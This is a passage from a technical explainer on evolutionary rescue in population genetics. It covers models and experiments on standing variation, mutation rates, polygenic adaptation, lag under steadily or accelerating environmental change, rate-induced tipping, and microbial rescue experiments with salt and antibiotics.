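The two formulas differ only in the number of copies, N₀p₀ or N₀u/r. Orr and Unckless (2014) therefore concluded that standing variation is the more likely source of rescue when p₀ exceeds u/r. In the example, u/r is one in 50,000, or two copies in a population of 100,000. The rule does not depend on s or on population size. A faster decline lowers the threshold because it reduces the number of new mutants but not the number of copies already present.

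The allele's earlier frequency depended on its effect on fitness at the time. If it reduced fitness by a fraction c, selection removed it while mutation recreated it, and its average frequency was about u/c. Under the rule, standing variation then matters more when c is less than r. This limit on c is slightly too high, because an allele with a low average frequency is often absent from a small population. The 2008 calculation accounts for this and, when N₀u is small, lowers the limit in the example from 0.05 to about 0.03.

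The table gives the 2008 results for a population of 10,000, with u at one in a million and s at 0.03.

| Source of the rescue allele | Chance of rescue, r = 0.01 | Chance of rescue, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| New mutation | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Existing allele that used to reduce fitness by 1 per cent | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Existing allele that used to have no effect | 10.5% | 9.3% |

Doubling the decline rate cuts the chance of rescue by new mutation to a quarter but barely affects rescue by a formerly neutral allele. Selection never kept such an allele rare, so it may have drifted to hundreds of copies, in which case at least one will almost certainly survive. The main uncertainty is whether the population has the allele. These are the best odds in the table, but they assume that an allele with no effect in the old environment can raise absolute fitness above 1 in the new one. Orr and Unckless leave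 open how often such alleles do this.

A população crash also hinders adaptation from new mutations more than adaptation from standing variation. *Genome evolution in an endangered freshwater mussel* (2025) applied similar population-genetic models to the mussel's DNA and population decline. It estimated that adapting through new mutation would take about 280 times as long as before the decline, while adaptation from standing variation would be about half as likely. A smaller population produces fewer mutations immediately but loses its existing diversity only over many generations. The estimates concern the ability to adapt after a decline, not the odds of surviving one, but they suggest that a recently depleted species depends almost entirely on the variation it still has.

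### Why successful mutants look lucky

Orr and Unckless also calculated when an average rescued population starts growing again. If the allele was already present in a few copies, the trough comes after

t = ln(2rN₀)/s

generations. For a population of 100,000 with r at 0.05 and s at 0.1, that is 92 generations, and the population falls to about 2,000. Half of those survivors are mutants. If the allele has to arise by new mutation, the time is ln(2sN₀)/s, or 99 generations, and the trough is about 1,400.

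The mutant's advantage has by far the largest effect on the timing, because N₀ and r appear only inside the logarithm. Doubling s to 0.2 brings the trough for an existing allele forward to generation 46 and raises it to about 13,000.

A simpler calculation starts with one mutant and lets its descendants multiply at the average rate of 5 per cent per generation. By this calculation, the population reaches its lowest point, about 630 individuals, at generation 115. This is too pessimistic because it applies the average growth rate of all mutants to the few that succeed.

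About nine out of ten mutant lines in the example die out. These lines count as zeros in the average number of descendants per mutant, so the surviving lines must have about ten times that number on average. They usually gain this lead in their first few generations, when a mutant's line is much less likely to die out if the mutant happens to leave four offspring instead of one. A successful line therefore grows as if it had started with 1/[2(s − r)] copies, which is ten in the example. The biologist John Maynard Smith had noticed the same effect in populations of stable size. Anyone who studies only the populations that recovered may mistake this early luck for a larger benefit from the mutation.

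Recoveries also vary widely by chance. The standard deviation of the number of mutants is about as large as the mean, so a population's trough may be much earlier, later or deeper than the formulas predict.

### One gene or many

These results apply when one mutation is enough. Biologists disagree about whether rescue is more likely when a trait depends on many genes. Tatiana Bellagio and Moises Exposito-Alonso tested this in *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue*, using the thale cress simulations mentioned earlier. They ran 47,250 simulations, 150 for each combination of nine settings for the number of variants behind the trait, five heritabilities and seven sizes of environmental shift.

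Each population started with 2,310 plants, ten from each of 231 real lines, in a habitat that could hold 900. A surviving plant left about seven offspring on average. The fitness curve was extremely narrow, so that only plants within about a fifth of a standard deviation of the new optimum could expect to replace themselves. (The standard deviation here is that of the plants' genetic values for the trait.)

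Having many variants remained an advantage for shifts of up to three standard deviations, where 38 to 99 per cent of all populations survived. For shifts of five to seven standard deviations, having few variants was better, but only 1 to 9 per cent of all populations survived.

The shape of the trait distribution explains the reversal. When many genes contribute, trait values follow a bell curve. In a population of 2,310, about three plants should lie more than three standard deviations above the average, and practically none more than five. If no plant comes near the new optimum, selection has no well-adapted plants to favour. A single gene can produce much more extreme values relative to the rest of the population. If 2 per cent of an inbred population carry the only variant that affects a trait, the carriers lie seven standard deviations from the average. Whether they save the population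 depends on whether the new optimum is close to their trait value.

Outcomes were therefore easier to predict when many genes were involved. With more than 30 variants, a simple rule based mainly on the size of the shift and the heritability correctly classified 91 per cent of the test runs. The dividing line between survival and extinction was a shift of about 3.5 standard deviations. With fewer than 30 variants, the best such rule was to predict extinction every time, which was usually right but misclassified every population that survived.

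Earlier theorists disagreed about whether populations adapt better when many genes control a trait. As Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso recount, Gomulkiewicz, Holt and colleagues argued in 2010 that spreading an effect over more genes weakens selection on each one and slows adaptation. Kardos and Luikart found in 2021 that populations did better when many genes controlled the trait. The simulations suggest that both can be right, depending on the size of the shift. The shift in the 2021 study was 3.2 standard deviations, within or close to the range where many genes help, while the 2010 argument fits more extreme shifts. Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso attribute part of the 2010 result to its assumption that fitness starts out equally variable however many genes are involved.

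The simulations ran for only ten generations, and a population counted as a survivor if it had any members left at the end. Some survivors may still have been declining, or may have survived so far by luck. Selection was so severe that the first few generations probably determined most outcomes, but under milder selection ten generations would be far too few. In the one-gene example above, the population starts growing again only after about 90 generations.

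The simulated plants also had no new mutations, so the simulations don't cover rescue by new mutations, which Orr and Unckless first analysed. Thale cress fertilises itself 97 per cent of the time, which makes it harder to bring useful variants from different plants together. When adaptation depends on many genes, species that outcross more would probably do better than these results suggest.

### Raising the mutation rate

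Since only the product N₀u matters, a small population could in principle make up for its size by mutating faster. Some bacteria, called mutators, mutate much faster than others of their species, usually because their DNA repair is faulty. Some mutator strains of *E. coli* mutate 1,000 times as fast as typical laboratory strains.

But most mutations with any effect are harmful. In *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, Tuffaha and Wahl (2025) modeled both effects in an asexual population of up to 10,000 in a worsening environment. In their model, one in 5,000 mutations could save the population. Growth fell in proportion to the mutation rate and stopped at one mutation per genome per generation.

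In the cases studied, allowing mutators to arise increased the chance of rescue by up to 40 per cent. Strong mutators helped most when the ordinary mutation rate was low. As the ordinary rate rose, the benefit shrank and then reversed. For example, a mutator with five times the ordinary rate cannot grow once the ordinary rate reaches a fifth of the lethal one. Beyond that point, such mutators only reduce the number of healthy individuals that might produce a rescue mutation.

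At low mutation rates, if a fraction α of the population already consists of mutators that mutate F times as fast as the rest, the supply of rescue mutations rises by a proportion (F − 1)α. For example, if 5 per cent of the population mutates five times as fast, the supply rises by 20 per cent. The chance of rescue, if small, also rises by roughly 20 per cent. Adding 20 per cent more ordinary individuals would have the same effect.

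In the simulations, mutators never took over in a constant environment. They did so only under stress, when a mutator happened to produce the rescue mutation and its descendants inherited both that mutation and the high mutation rate. A drug that fails to clear an infection could therefore leave behind bacteria that are resistant and quicker to evolve resistance to the next drug. This depends on the two traits staying together, as they do in the model because it has no recombination. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction, because Tuffaha and Wahl modeled the harm from mutation as linear for simplicity and kept the population far smaller than most bacterial populations to reduce computing time.

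### Delay without rescue

A mutation that leaves absolute fitness below 1 cannot save a population by itself, but it might delay extinction, as the slower-declining type did in the first section's example.

Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien (2017), in *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population*, found that new mutations seldom have such an effect. They gave each genetic type a growth rate g, negative if the type is declining, and a variance v for the random variation in reproduction. The chance that the descendants of one unit of population have all died by time t is

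f(t) = exp(−2g/[v(1 − e^(−gt))])

If f(t) is the chance that a population starting from one unit is extinct by time t, the chance for a population of x units of the same type is f(t) raised to the power x. If the population contains several types, its chance of extinction is the product of the chances for each type. A new mutation changes this product very little because it replaces only one member of the population and leaves the risk for the others unchanged.

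This is consistent with the earlier example, where the slower-declining type started with 40 members. A single mutant with a fitness of 0.9 has only about a one in twelve chance of having any descendants after ten generations. With 40 such individuals, the chance that at least one line lasts that long is about 97 per cent. So standing variation can considerably delay the extinction of a doomed population, while a new mutation usually disappears too soon to do so.

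Gomulkiewicz and colleagues compare a population that declines at a rate of 0.2 with one that grows at 0.2, with v at 1 in both cases. Starting from one unit, the declining population has an even chance of being extinct after 2.3 time units, and the growing one after 4.3. The growing population still has a 67 per cent chance of dying out eventually. Starting from ten units, the same formula gives the growing population a 98 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, while the declining one has an even chance of being extinct by time 9.6. A change in growth rate this large therefore makes little difference to the last few individuals but can decide whether a slightly larger group survives.

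The model also implies that a given improvement in growth rate extends the lifespan of a thriving population more than that of a struggling one. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this. They find some laboratory support for their main result. They judged by eye from published graphs that bacterial populations that failed to adapt to streptomycin died out at about the same time whether or not they had started with diverse genes. This evidence is weak because the experiment was not designed to measure delay.

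A mutation that slows a population's decline without stopping it can still lead to rescue by giving a second mutation time to arise. Cancer cells with an abnormal number of chromosomes, called aneuploid cells, sometimes tolerate a drug better than others. *Evolutionary rescue by aneuploidy in tumors exposed to anticancer drugs* considers a case in which ordinary cells decline by 4 per cent a day and aneuploid cells by only 0.01 per cent. Without aneuploidy, a small tumour that recovers does so after an average of 25 days (1/0.04), because by then few cells remain to mutate. With aneuploidy, the average is about 10,000 days (1/0.04 + 1/0.0001). On these figures, a small tumour that has been shrinking for years could still produce a fully resistant cell and grow back.

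## How fast a continuing change can be followed

In the models described so far, the environment changes once and then stays the same. In a steadily warming climate, the best trait value shifts a little every generation, so even a well-adapted population will fall behind if it stops adapting.

Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the standard model of adaptation to continuing change in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995 with simulations of populations of limited size with explicitly modeled genes. Bürger and Krall's *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (2004) sets out the combined theory. It keeps the bell-shaped fitness curve of the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model but moves the optimum by a fixed amount each generation. In this section, v is that amount, usually measured in standard deviations of the trait. When the optimum keeps moving, biologists call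 the maladaptation, d, the lag.

### A constant lag

Each generation, selection removes a fraction a of the lag and the moving optimum adds v:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)dₜ + v

A well-adapted population starts with no lag, so selection barely moves its average trait at first and the lag grows. A larger lag means stronger selection, and eventually the average trait moves as far each generation as the optimum does. The lag then stays at

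d = v/a

If a is 0.025, as in the earlier example with a heritability of 0.5, and v is 0.02, the lag settles at 0.8 standard deviations. At any constant speed of change, this population's average trait ends up matching the value that was best 1/a, or 40, generations earlier.

The resulting loss of fitness is the lag load. In the notation of the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model, a population with a steady lag has

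mean fitness = Ŵ × exp(−v²/[2a²(w + P)])

The speed enters as a square, so the load is slight at low speeds and climbs steeply at high ones. Growth stops when the lag reaches d*, the gap at which mean fitness equals 1. The critical rate of change is therefore

v_c = a × d* = h²P × √(2 ln Ŵ/(w + P))

The table uses the earlier values (w = 19, P = 1, Ŵ = 1.1 and h² = 0.5).

| Speed of the optimum | Steady lag | Mean fitness |
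|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.08 |
| 0.04 | 1.6 | 1.03 |
| 0.049 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

Doubling the heritability doubles the critical rate. A higher reproductive capacity, Ŵ, helps much less, because the critical rate is proportional to the square root of ln Ŵ. Raising Ŵ from 1.1 to 1.21 doubles the population's maximum growth rate but increases the critical rate by only 41 per cent.

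The environment can change faster than a population's critical rate for a long time before the population's numbers fall, because the lag behind the optimum takes time to build up. In the example, an optimum that moves at 0.06 per generation will eventually wipe the population out, but mean fitness stays above 1 for the first 66 generations. At 0.05, only just above the limit, mean fitness stays above 1 for almost 150 generations. Throughout this time the average trait moves in the right direction, so a field biologist could easily conclude that the population was coping.

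The steady lag also depends on the shape of the fitness curve. With a bell-shaped curve, the pull of selection increases in proportion to the lag, however large the lag. *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022) points out that theorists usually assume this because it is mathematically convenient and there is no strong evidence for an alternative. If selection weakens far from the optimum, the pull has a maximum. Once the optimum moves faster than this maximum pull can match, the lag grows without limit, and the population collapses with little warning. Chevin and Bridle call such thresholds evolutionary tipping points.

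### The limit in numbers

Bürger and Lynch concluded that a typical population could follow an optimum moving at about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, though they thought the true limit might be as low as 0.01.

Typical field values give a similar answer. Gomulkiewicz and Houle applied the formula to a population that doubles each generation, using median values from published studies for selection strength and distance from the optimum. This population needs a heritability about twice the speed of change, so the average heritability for traits related to fitness, 0.2 to 0.3, allows a speed of 0.10 to 0.14. If the population grows by only 10 per cent per generation, the same heritability allows a speed of 0.04 to 0.06. Even with a heritability of 1, the doubling population could not keep up with a speed above about 0.5.

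Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, estimated a lower practical limit of 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, drew heritability and mutation from distributions fitted to published measurements, and used a range of selection strengths that matched field studies. Each population's optimum moved at a random speed. Only about 5 per cent of the populations survived all 240,000 generations, and the median speed of change among the survivors was 0.03 standard deviations per generation. The survivors gained about twice as much new variation from mutation as the others, and adjusting for this lowered the median to 0.019. The critical-rate formula gave 0.022 for the same populations.

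Surviving 240,000 generations is a very strict test. The 2 to 4 per cent figure is a speed that a population can sustain indefinitely, and populations can survive faster changes for a while. The median population in the simulations lasted 141 generations. That number is too optimistic, because the simulation restored every population to 1,000 each generation as long as any members survived to breed. If a population counts as lost once half its members die in a single generation, the median falls to 47 generations.

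Selection experiments can sustain faster change than these limits allow for wild populations, because the experimenters breed the population back to full size each generation. In fruit flies, for instance, the number of abdominal bristles has changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. The experimenters typically allowed only 5 to 20 per cent of individuals to breed, and selection that intense would shrink a wild population.

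The simulations leave out plasticity, which could raise the limit greatly. Great tits, for example, lay their eggs earlier in warm springs without genetic change. Pagel and colleagues cite a model in which the birds could follow warming of nearly 0.5°C a year with this response, but only 0.028°C without it. They are wary of the higher figure because the model assumes that plasticity has no drawbacks and works just as well in extreme conditions. The lower figure is not far above the current global warming rate of about 0.02°C a year.

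### Why small populations tolerate less

The critical rate is proportional to heritable variation, and small populations usually have less variation and are less able to increase it. In Bürger and Lynch's simulations, genetic variation rose once the optimum began to move if the population was large enough, but stayed roughly constant in small populations. Populations of more than a few hundred therefore lasted longer than the formula predicts from their initial variation. Genetic variation also rose after a sudden shift in the optimum in some of Barfield and Holt's simulations.

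If the population starts to shrink, the extinction vortex described earlier also reduces a, so the steady lag, v/a, grows even though the optimum moves no faster.

Bürger and Krall conclude that a population of up to a few hundred is almost certain to die out if the optimum moves by just a few per cent of a standard deviation per generation. At 10 per cent or more, even a large population is unlikely to last long. This limits what conservation managers can achieve by increasing numbers. A larger population is much better protected against random accidents, but once the optimum moves faster than the critical rate, extra individuals mostly delay extinction.

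Other factors lower the limit further. Mild random fluctuations around the moving optimum can shorten the expected survival time by a factor of ten or more, mostly in populations that would otherwise have lasted thousands of generations. Selection on other traits that the same genes affect also shortens survival. In the simulations, populations survived longest when selection on the moving trait was fairly strong but not extreme. Very strong selection removed the variation needed for further adaptation, while weak selection let populations lag far behind the optimum.

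### Losing the best-adapted individuals

Asexual populations face a further limit that can matter even when they are large. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard theory, which assumes an infinite population, with simulations that follow every individual.

In their model each individual gives birth at a rate of 1, so a time unit is roughly a generation. Its death rate rises with the square of its distance from the optimum and with crowding. Each offspring differs from its parent by a small random mutation, with a standard deviation of σ. If K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support, the infinite-population theory predicts that the population will settle at a fraction of K equal to

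1 − v²/(2σ²) − σ/2

where v is now in the model's own trait units. On this theory, the population dies out only if v exceeds about 1.4σ, and K has no effect on the limit.

The simulated asexual populations followed this prediction at low speeds, but above a certain speed their numbers fell far below the prediction. Without sex, useful mutations from different individuals cannot come together in one descendant, so the best-adapted individuals become the ancestors of all later generations. An infinite population always has some members at the optimum, but in a finite population the optimum can move beyond the best-adapted individual alive, and later generations then descend from a maladapted ancestor. Hall and colleagues call the resulting reduction in fitness the loss load. It adds to the usual reduction in fitness from following a moving optimum.

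How large must a population be to keep some members at the optimum? In the infinite-population solution, trait values follow a bell curve with a variance of σ, centred a distance v/σ behind the optimum. The share of individuals near the optimum is roughly exp(−v²/(2σ³)), and the population can expect to contain at least one if K times this share is 1 or more. The borderline is

ln K ≈ v²/(2σ³)

Suppose σ is 0.01. At a speed of 0.004, the optimum is four standard deviations ahead of the average, and a population of about 3,000 should include an individual close to it. At 0.008, the optimum is eight standard deviations ahead, and the population would need about 80 trillion members to include one. Yet the infinite-population theory predicts that at this speed the population will be at about two-thirds of its carrying capacity.

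By the same formula, a population loses its optimal individuals when the speed of change reaches √(2σ³ ln K). For a population of 10,000 this is about 0.0043, less than a third of the 0.014 at which an infinite population would die out. For a population of a million it is only 0.0053, so a hundredfold increase in size raises it by 22 per cent. These figures are rough because they use only the largest term of the formula. The collapse starts at these speeds, and extinction comes at a somewhat higher one.

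Simulations of sexual populations matched the infinite-population theory. Sex mixes genes from the many individuals near the average, so adaptation does not depend on the few best-adapted individuals. But this comparison assumed an unlimited number of genes with tiny effects. Bürger and Lynch found that with a limited number of genes, finite sexual populations also died out under slower environmental change than simple theory predicted, because chance reduced their genetic variation.

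The loss load arises when mutations are frequent and small. When they are rarer and larger, an average individual's offspring can occasionally surpass the best individual alive, and Hall and colleagues found that the loss load then disappears. They have not worked out exactly how far the leading individuals advance with each successful mutation, so they can explain the collapse better than they can predict its depth.

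### Waiting for a mutation as conditions worsen

The speed of deterioration matters for a different reason in the many microbes that adapt to a drug through a single mutation of large effect. In *Adapt or perish*, Marrec and Bitbol (2020) modeled asexual microbes whose division rate falls towards zero along an S-shaped curve. They kept the curve's midpoint fixed and varied its steepness. The ordinary cells always die out eventually, so the population survives only if a suitable mutant arises and multiplies.

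The chance of rescue is 1 − exp(−Σ), the same form as in Orr and Unckless's calculation for a sudden change. Σ is the expected number of successful mutants: the number that appear at each moment times their chance of survival, added up over the whole decline. Mutants that appear early rarely survive, because they have no advantage yet and the habitat is full of competitors. A mutant that appears just before the ordinary cells vanish has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of surviving in the main simulations, but few appear so late because few cells remain to produce them.

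A slower decline gives the population more cell divisions in which to produce a mutant, so rescue becomes likely at a much smaller Kμ (the carrying capacity multiplied by the chance of mutation per division). If the change is almost instantaneous, ordinary cells stop dividing at once and only existing mutants can save the population, so rescue becomes likely only when Kμ is about 1. It made little difference whether the mutants did equally well in all conditions or only in the new ones.

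Marrec and Bitbol infer that doctors should avoid raising antibiotic doses gradually. Their model supports this for resistance that takes one mutation, but it does not cover resistance that builds up through several mutations, each of which raises the dose the cells can survive. Laboratory experiments have compared slow and fast deterioration directly.

### Collapse caused by speed

A system can collapse because conditions change too quickly, even if it could have survived the same total change at a slower pace. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) explains that in the more familiar kind of tipping point, conditions cross a fixed threshold at which the stable state disappears or loses its stability.

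Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, argue that failed evolutionary rescue is a case of rate-induced tipping. Their model tracks population size, n, and a single trait. With their parameter values, and with d as the lag, it becomes

n′ = n(−1 − d² + 3n − n²)

d′ = v − 0.002d

where n′ and d′ are rates of change per time step and all units are arbitrary. A perfectly adapted population settles at an n of about 2.6. Below about 0.4 it dies out however well adapted it is, because the model includes an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when there are too few others around. No stable population is possible if the lag stays above about 1.12. Evolution closes the gap over roughly 500 time steps, while population size responds within a few.

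Arnscheidt and Rothman moved the optimum from 5 to 8. When the shift took 1,200 time steps, the population declined and then recovered. When it took 1,000, the population died out. The lag peaked at about 1.14 in the slower run and 1.30 in the faster one. The threshold calculated from the published equations is roughly 1,220 steps, slightly longer than the shift the population survived, so the two runs are better evidence that a threshold exists than of exactly where it lies.

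The critical speed depends on how long the change lasts. If the change is much shorter than 500 steps, the population has no time to adapt, so only the total shift matters and the critical speed is inversely proportional to the duration. If the change is much longer, the lag settles and the critical speed levels off at the adaptation rate multiplied by the tolerable lag, 0.002 × 1.12. Lynch and Lande's model gives the same product, a × d*. The table gives approximate limits calculated from the equations.

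| Duration of the change (time steps) | Critical speed | Largest total shift survived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.0035 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 22 |

A shift smaller than 1.12 is harmless at any speed. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model without evolution, in which a species must spread across the landscape to follow its habitat. The species survived short displacements at any speed, but survived longer ones only below a critical rate.

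The threshold is sharp partly because the model is simple, with one trait, a fixed amount of genetic variation, no chance events and an environment that the population cannot affect. Arnscheidt and Rothman therefore also simulated many individuals that mutate, compete and contribute to a shared resource. In about 20,000 runs, they raised the cost of contributing at different speeds. The inverse relationship between critical speed and duration reappeared for changes shorter than about 20,000 time steps, the evolutionary timescale of that model. For longer changes, the critical speed again levelled off, but the boundary was less sharp, and identical treatments could lead to either survival or extinction.

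Both models contain an Allee effect. Arnscheidt and Rothman think it is probably not essential, because a large enough lag makes growth negative without one. Their claim that failed rescue and rate-induced extinction are the same thing holds only if the population could live in the final environment once adapted to it. If no trait value allows growth there, slowing the change only delays extinction. Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that human societies may have similar thresholds, though their models do not represent societies.

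### When the change accelerates

A constant speed is the easiest continuing change to follow. If the optimum speeds up, the lag may never settle. The following derivation is new and does not come from any of the works cited here. It assumes that the speed starts at v₀ and grows exponentially at a rate g, while the adaptation rate a stays fixed:

d′ = v₀ × exp(gt) − a × d

Starting from no lag, the solution is

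d = v₀ × [exp(gt) − exp(−at)]/(a + g)

The second exponential soon becomes negligible, after which the lag grows at the rate g. For any fixed a, it eventually exceeds any tolerable limit L. This happens after approximately

t = ln[L(a + g)/v₀]/g

With a and g both at 0.1, v₀ at 0.01 and a tolerable lag of 1, it takes about 30 time units. The table shows how this time changes when one of these values changes.

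| Change from the starting values | Time until the lag exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Adaptation rate doubled | 34 |
| Adaptation rate ten times as high | 47 |
| Tolerable lag doubled | 37 |
| Initial speed halved | 37 |
| Growth rate of the speed halved | 54 |

Doubling the adaptation rate a adds only about 4 time units. However high a already is, doubling it adds at most ln 2/g, or about 7 units here, which is the time the optimum takes to double its speed. Slowing the acceleration helps far more, because g divides the whole expression. If the optimum moved at a constant speed, doubling a would halve the lag permanently.

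The lag is also a late indicator of danger. The speed passes the highest sustainable value, a × L, after 23 time units, when the lag is only half the tolerable limit.

*Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) models an optimum whose position is proportional to time raised to a power α. If α is below 1, the optimum keeps slowing down and the lag load eventually falls to zero. If α is exactly 1, the load is constant. If α is above 1, the load grows without limit, so even a slight acceleration is fatal if it never ends. Exponential acceleration is an extreme case of this.

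The conclusion fails if the acceleration stops early enough. In the example, if the speed levels off before time 23, the lag never exceeds 1. The conclusion also fails if adaptation accelerates fast enough. If a grows at the same exponential rate as the speed, the lag settles at the initial ratio v₀/a, which is 0.1 here. If a grows at a slower exponential rate, the lag still exceeds the limit, but later. In the biological models, a is h²P/(w + P), which is always below 1 per generation, so a population cannot speed up its adaptation indefinitely unless its generations keep getting shorter.

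## Experiments with yeast and bacteria

Rescue theory predicts probabilities, which researchers can measure only by putting many similar populations through the same crisis. Microbes make this practical because yeast can divide every two hours and a plastic plate holds 96 cultures in wells the size of a pencil eraser. The share of cultures that survive is an estimate of the chance of rescue.

Bell sorts the experiments by how the stress arrives. In a pulse experiment, populations go straight from good conditions into severe stress, so they depend mostly on variation they already have. In a press experiment, they live under chronic or rising stress for many generations. If each population starts from a single cell, any genetic adaptation must come from new mutations. A press–pulse experiment starts with milder stress and ends with a lethal dose, to test whether the earlier exposure helped.

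### A threshold in lethal salt

Bell and Gonzalez's 2009 experiments, in which they put yeast into lethal salt, were pulse experiments. The populations followed the U-shaped curve, which they used to work out how many cells had been resistant from the start. Late in a recovery, almost every living cell descends from a resistant one, so an experimenter can calculate back from the population size to the number of resistant cells present when the yeast was put into the salt. If a culture of 10 million cells collapses and then regrows to 1 million, by which time the resistant cells have doubled 15 times, about 30 of the original cells must have been resistant, or three per million.

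According to Uecker and colleagues, the estimate agreed with an independent one from plating, in which researchers spread cells on a solid medium and count the colonies that grow. It also correctly predicted the starting size below which rescue became unlikely. This is roughly the size at which a population contains one resistant cell on average, about 330,000 cells in the illustration. The odds below assume that chance alone decides which populations receive the resistant cells.

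| Resistant cells expected | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

The chance of rescue rises steadily but steeply around the threshold, from 10 to 95 per cent over a thirtyfold increase in starting population. The salt threshold applies to the population before it starts falling, unlike Nc in the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model. A strain with ten times as many resistant cells per million would have a threshold one-tenth as high.

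The prediction assumes that every resistant cell founds a lasting line. That would be badly wrong for the slow-growing mutants in the earlier Orr and Unckless example, nine out of ten of which disappeared, but it seems to have been close enough for the yeast. If most resistant yeast cells had died out, populations would have needed several of them in order to survive, and the threshold would have been well above the predicted size.

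A few resistant cells had time to refill a small culture within 25 generations, because 25 doublings turn one cell into about 34 million.

### Population size in bacteria

In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer and colleagues varied population size by growing bacteria for 24 hours in either 0.2 or 1.5 millilitres of broth. The small populations had between 400 million and a billion cells each, and the large ones had 3 to 7.5 billion. They then added streptomycin at one of four doses. After 86 hours, 25 of the 48 large populations were still alive, but only 3 of the 47 small ones were.

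The team estimated separately that about one cell in 3.94 billion mutates to become resistant. At that rate, the chance that at least one resistant mutant arose before exposure to the drug was 10 to 22 per cent in a small population and 53 to 85 per cent in a large one. The observed survival rates, 6 and 52 per cent, were just below those ranges. Some resistant cells may have died by chance before they could multiply, which would explain the small shortfall.

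The two survival rates are also consistent with every cell having the same tiny chance of founding a recovery. If so, the large populations' survival rate implies that four or five of the 47 small populations should have survived, and three did.

Martin, Aguilée and colleagues, in *The probability of evolutionary rescue*, fitted a model of rescue to experimental results from yeast and *Pseudomonas*. Fitting the model gives the per capita rate of rescue, the chance that any one starting cell leads to a recovery. For the large *Pseudomonas* populations, a simple version of the calculation gives a rate between one in 4 billion and one in 10 billion. Martin and colleagues described the agreement between their model and the experiments as qualitative and proposed more quantitative tests.

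A model can fit the effect of population size on rescue well without showing whether the rescuing mutation was present at the start or arose during the decline. The number of resistant cells from each source increases in proportion to the starting size, so both produce the same curve. Ramsayer and colleagues used timing instead. At the bacteria's fastest rate, one doubling every 40 minutes, a single cell needs about 21 hours to become 2 billion. One resistant cell present at the start could therefore explain a full recovery within the experiment. The populations that recovered last might have been rescued by new mutations, or by existing mutants that were slow to start growing.

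Bacteria from recovered populations stayed resistant after about seven generations without streptomycin, so their resistance was probably inherited rather than a temporary tolerance. A fading dose is also an unlikely explanation, because the drug in the cultures could still kill sensitive cells after 72 hours. The team could not completely exclude the possibility that bacterial films on the vessel walls sheltered some cells early on.

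On the second day, while numbers were still falling in the large populations, those that eventually recovered were declining more slowly than the rest. Slower decline was moderately correlated (0.46) with a higher share of resistant cells. A change in the rate of decline can therefore sometimes reveal a rescue before the population starts to grow.

The dose made no detectable difference to survival. The resistant cells could grow at 200 micrograms per millilitre, twice the highest dose in the population-size experiment, and once a mutation protects against every dose used, raising the dose within that range changes little. The result therefore need not contradict the prediction that harsher change makes rescue less likely. With other drugs, fewer mutations provide resistance as the dose rises. Uecker and colleagues cite work by Harmand and others in which *E. coli* mutated to resistance less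 often as the concentration of nalidixic acid rose.

### Diversity and the supply of mutations

In a separate experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues varied genetic diversity without changing population size. They grew eight populations for about 100 generations, then mixed them. Some test populations came from this mixture, while others were each grown from a single cell from it. After exposure to streptomycin, 60 to 80 per cent of the mixed populations recovered, depending on the dose, compared with 40 per cent of those grown from a single cell.

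The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Each combination of dose and diversity had only ten populations, so each percentage has a standard error of about 15 points. The mixed populations had, on average, more than ten times as many resistant mutants. If these mutants had been spread evenly, nearly all of the mixed populations should have recovered, so a few populations probably held most of them.

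Hybridisation is a quicker way to create diversity. In *Hybridization facilitates evolutionary rescue* (2014), Stelkens, Brockhurst and colleagues made 16 crosses within a wild yeast species, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, and 16 between it and baker's yeast, *S. cerevisiae*, which differs from it by about 14 per cent in its DNA. They tested the grandchildren of each cross, which had inherited different mixtures of the parents' genes, in 30 populations, making 960 in all. Each population started with about ten viable cells.

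Every three days the team moved one per cent of each culture into fresh medium. They raised the salt concentration from zero to 40, 80, 120 and finally 160 grams per litre, with extra rounds at 80 and 120 so that useful alleles could spread. More of the two-species populations than the single-species ones survived the high salt, and the parent strains died out earliest. Hybridisation therefore raised the salt concentration that populations could survive, but none survived two rounds at 160 grams per litre.

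Two-species hybrids survived better than single-species crosses only after sexual reproduction had reshuffled the genes of their distantly related parents into many combinations, a few of which tolerated salt well. In the first generation, when all cells of a given cross are genetically alike, the hybrids survived no better than single-species crosses.

This result is encouraging for yeast, but it leaves out most of the harm done by crossing two species. About 99 per cent of the offspring of these crosses cannot live even in good conditions. Stelkens and colleagues adjusted for this by starting every population with the same number of viable cells. A single surviving yeast cell can then refill a well by dividing. An endangered animal population that lost nearly all its young to failed hybrids could not recover this way.

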